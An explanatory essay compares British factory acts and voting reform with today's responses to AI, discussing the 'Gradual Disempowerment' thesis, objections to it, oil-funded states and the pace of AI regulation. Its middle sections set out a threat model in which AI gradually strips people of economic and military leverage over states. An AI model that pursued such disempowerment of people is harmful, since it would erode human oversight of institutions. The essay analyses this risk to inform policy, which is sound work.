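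The Factory Act of 1833 was the first factory law to work reasonably well. It banned work under the age of nine in most textile mills, limited children under thirteen to nine hours a day and required them to attend school. Above all, it created four paid posts for inspectors, who could enter mills and question workers. The inspectors could not watch several thousand mills, and many owners evaded the law, but the inspectors' reports gave reformers evidence. Parliament extended protection to women in 1844 and limited women and young people to ten hours a day in 1847. In 1867 it applied similar rules to many other industries.

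Workers also organised. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800. It lifted the ban in 1824, but employers could still have strikers prosecuted. Laws of 1871 and 1875 gave unions legal protection and allowed peaceful picketing. By then many union members could vote. After the Reform Act of 1832, about one man in five in England and Wales could vote, and after 1867 about one in three. The 1884 act raised the share to roughly two in three across the United Kingdom. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

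Each gain made the next one easier. Once workers in the towns could vote, for example, both main parties wanted their support and had a reason to protect unions. Unions could then raise money for election campaigns and later helped found the Labour Party. But the early concessions came before most workers could vote, so voting can't explain the whole process.

### Why the powerful gave way

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. If hungry workers riot, the government can promise them cheap bread, but they know it can withdraw the offer once they have gone home, so the promise may not stop them. Giving them the vote is more convincing because they can then defend the policy after the danger has passed. This argument fits Britain's 1832 Reform Act well, since rioters had burned much of central Bristol the year before.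 It fits the 1867 Reform Act less well because, although there were large demonstrations in Hyde Park, historians also emphasise that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli wanted to outmanoeuvre his rivals.

Other scholars emphasise what states needed from their people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers preparing for war needed money and recruits from their subjects, who could demand something in return. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage add that mass armies led governments to tax the rich more heavily, because it seemed fair to make rich men pay if the state forced poor men to risk their lives. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from under 10 percent before the First World War to more than 50 percent by its end.

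The timing of Britain's reforms supports this explanation only in part. By the OBR's figures, taxes fell from 12 to 7 percent of GDP during the nineteenth century while the electorate grew severalfold, the opposite of what one would expect if the government's need for revenue had driven reform. Britain also had no conscription until 1916, so a need for soldiers can't explain the reforms of 1867 and 1884. It does fit the 1918 reform, which let many men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21. Nineteenth-century workers had more leverage from their ability to stop work or riot than from paying taxes or serving as soldiers.

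The factory acts fit none of these explanations well. Children could not vote and were unlikely to start a revolution, and mill owners wanted their labour. Religious reformers campaigned for the acts, as did adult workers who hoped that shorter hours for children would mean shorter hours for everyone. Many landowners in Parliament were also willing to restrict manufacturers because they did not own mills. People with little power can therefore gain protection if others care about them or if the powerful disagree with each other. But the early acts protected people whose parents were hard to replace as workers, so nobody can tell how much moral arguments would have achieved without that advantage.

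### If the state no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. They think this need may matter more than voting, but that people overlook it because they have never seen what happens without it.

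AI could remove states' and corporations' need for people without any sudden takeover. A firm replaces an employee because software is cheaper, a ministry automates a decision because that is quicker, and an army buys autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Organisations that insisted on using people would tend to lose to those that didn't. Over many such decisions, people would lose their influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

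For states, Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxes and security. Suppose workers provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, and a policy angers them into a strike that cuts their taxable income by a tenth. The government loses 8 percent of its revenue. If AI companies provided most of the revenue and workers only 10 percent, the same strike would cost the government 1 percent, so it would have much less reason to avoid angering workers.

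Soldiers and police matter because they can refuse orders. The East India Company lost power after its own soldiers turned against it, but an army of machines would not mutiny over its treatment. AI could also help a government detect a protest movement before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people could lose both their economic leverage and revolution as a last resort.

Redistribution would solve only part of this problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would have to rely on the state to stay on their side even as it needed them less and they lost influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The same could happen in other areas. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, making governments and voters less likely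 to stop them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but have little influence over society's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem early, for example by tracking what share of large corporate decisions AI systems make. They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

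### Would people resist?

People would probably notice some of this and object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, new laws or people refusing to use AI.

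Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who think a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or vote for strict limits while it can still do only part of their work. He calls a sudden social break caused by such expectations a "social singularity". It could occur even if AI never became as powerful as people feared.

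British history supports him on the main point. Weavers, mill workers and religious campaigners helped shape industrialisation, and an account of the nineteenth century that left out the unions and the factory acts would be badly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider the possibility of resistance, but they reply that people might not manage to coordinate, because companies, states and culture would all be pushing in the same direction.

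The two positions may apply at different times. Strikes work while employers need the strikers, so people should be most able to resist early on, when AI has replaced only some of them. But people often organise only after a harm has become obvious. The handloom weavers, for instance, petitioned Parliament for help when their pay was already falling and manufacturers could easily find others to do the work.

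Another objection is that democracies already look after people they don't need as workers. Pensioners pay less tax than they did when they worked and seldom serve in armies, but governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them. But pensioners live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so this example does not show that voting would protect people if almost nobody's work mattered.

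People may still own and command the machines. A small group would then rule instead of AI, but the rest of the population would not regain its leverage. The British taxpayers who lent money to the East India Company in 1773 and the Bengalis who paid its taxes were also dealing with human directors.

### States that live on oil

States that get most of their money from oil are the closest existing test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income is rent from a resource. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments become less responsive to their citizens. They can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without relying on the public.

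The evidence on whether oil hinders democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been much less likely to become democracies than those with little. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Countries with oil also differ from those without it in their history and neighbours, so comparing the two groups can mislead.

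Oil states usually provide for their citizens' material needs. Kuwait and Qatar give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, and tax their wages little or not at all. This resembles relative disempowerment, in which people have comfort without much political power. However, Qatar weakens the idea that being needed is enough to give people power. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work, but they have far fewer rights than citizens. Employers can replace an individual migrant, and the government can deport one who causes trouble. People have leverage only if they can withhold something together and are hard to replace.

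Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its voters, courts and free press were already powerful, and it put much of the money into a public fund under parliamentary control. This suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the state has never had to manage without their labor and taxes. Every oil state also needs human soldiers and police. If AI replaced them as well as other workers, citizens could be in a weaker position than in any existing oil state.

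### How quickly lawmakers respond

Lawmakers have reacted to AI much sooner than they did to factories. The table dates industry from Richard Arkwright's first water-powered cotton mill and AI from the release of ChatGPT. Other starting dates would change the gaps somewhat.

| Change | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's mill, 1771 | First factory act, 1802 | 31 years |
| Arkwright's mill, 1771 | First effective factory act, 1833 | 62 years |
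| Arkwright's mill, 1771 | *Rerum Novarum*, 1891 | 120 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | about 9 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 20 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | about 3½ years |

In calendar time, the EU's response came about 37 times as quickly as the 1833 act. The difference is smaller if one allows for how fast each technology was growing. Britain used more than fifty times as much raw cotton in 1833 as in the early 1770s, which is between five and six doublings. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it doubled almost three times in the 20 months before the EU law came into force. By this rough measure, the EU responded about twice as quickly. Cotton use and task length are very different measures,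 so the comparison only shows why calendar time can mislead.

Passing a law is also easier than making it work. The EU act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of manipulation, and for others it mainly requires companies to assess and document risks. A Californian law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These laws apply to products that are still changing, whereas Parliament in 1833 was regulating an industry whose abuses had been known for decades. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for the worst violations, far more than the £20 maximum for a mill owner in 1833. But a factory inspector could see a child working after hours, while there may be no equally simple sign that an AI system is dangerous.

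The 1833 inspectors had to enforce an age limit when nobody could prove how old many children were, because England did not register births nationally until 1837. Surgeons instead certified that a child had the strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, and some certified children who were clearly younger. AI regulators now use a similar substitute measure. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Computation is easier to check than danger, but as methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation.

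Religious leaders have also responded to earlier social change. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Pope Leo XIII rejected socialism and defended private property, but said that employers owed workers a wage they could live on. He supported workers' associations and wanted the state to protect people from overwork. The letter encouraged Catholic unions and political parties in several countries. By 1891, though, Britain had been inspecting its factories for almost sixty years and its workers' wages had been rising for decades, so Leo XIII was judging arrangements that people could already observe.

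Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and has compared AI to another industrial revolution. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on protecting the human person in the time of AI, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He has taken a position while companies are still deciding how to use the technology. An encyclical can influence what Catholics ask of their employers and governments, but no inspectors enforce it, and a company can ignore it.

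An early response can set up institutions that learn from experience. The four factory inspectors appointed in 1833 were too few to enforce the law everywhere, but their reports helped Parliament write better laws. Waiting for full evidence also gives a new industry time to become rich and politically powerful, as the East India Company had by 1773.

But an early response can easily aim at the wrong target. The 1802 act protected apprentices, who mostly lived and worked at remote water-powered mills. Owners then built steam-powered mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. The act did not protect these children. Something similar nearly happened with the EU's AI law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included little on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared.

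Because nobody can foresee every use of AI, the most valuable early laws may be those that keep people able to respond later. A country could, for example, require human officers to authorise the use of force and protect officials who refuse illegal orders. Such laws would be easier to pass while governments still depend on soldiers, workers and taxpayers. A later government that no longer depended on them could still repeal the laws, but it would have to do so openly and against people who had become used to those rights.
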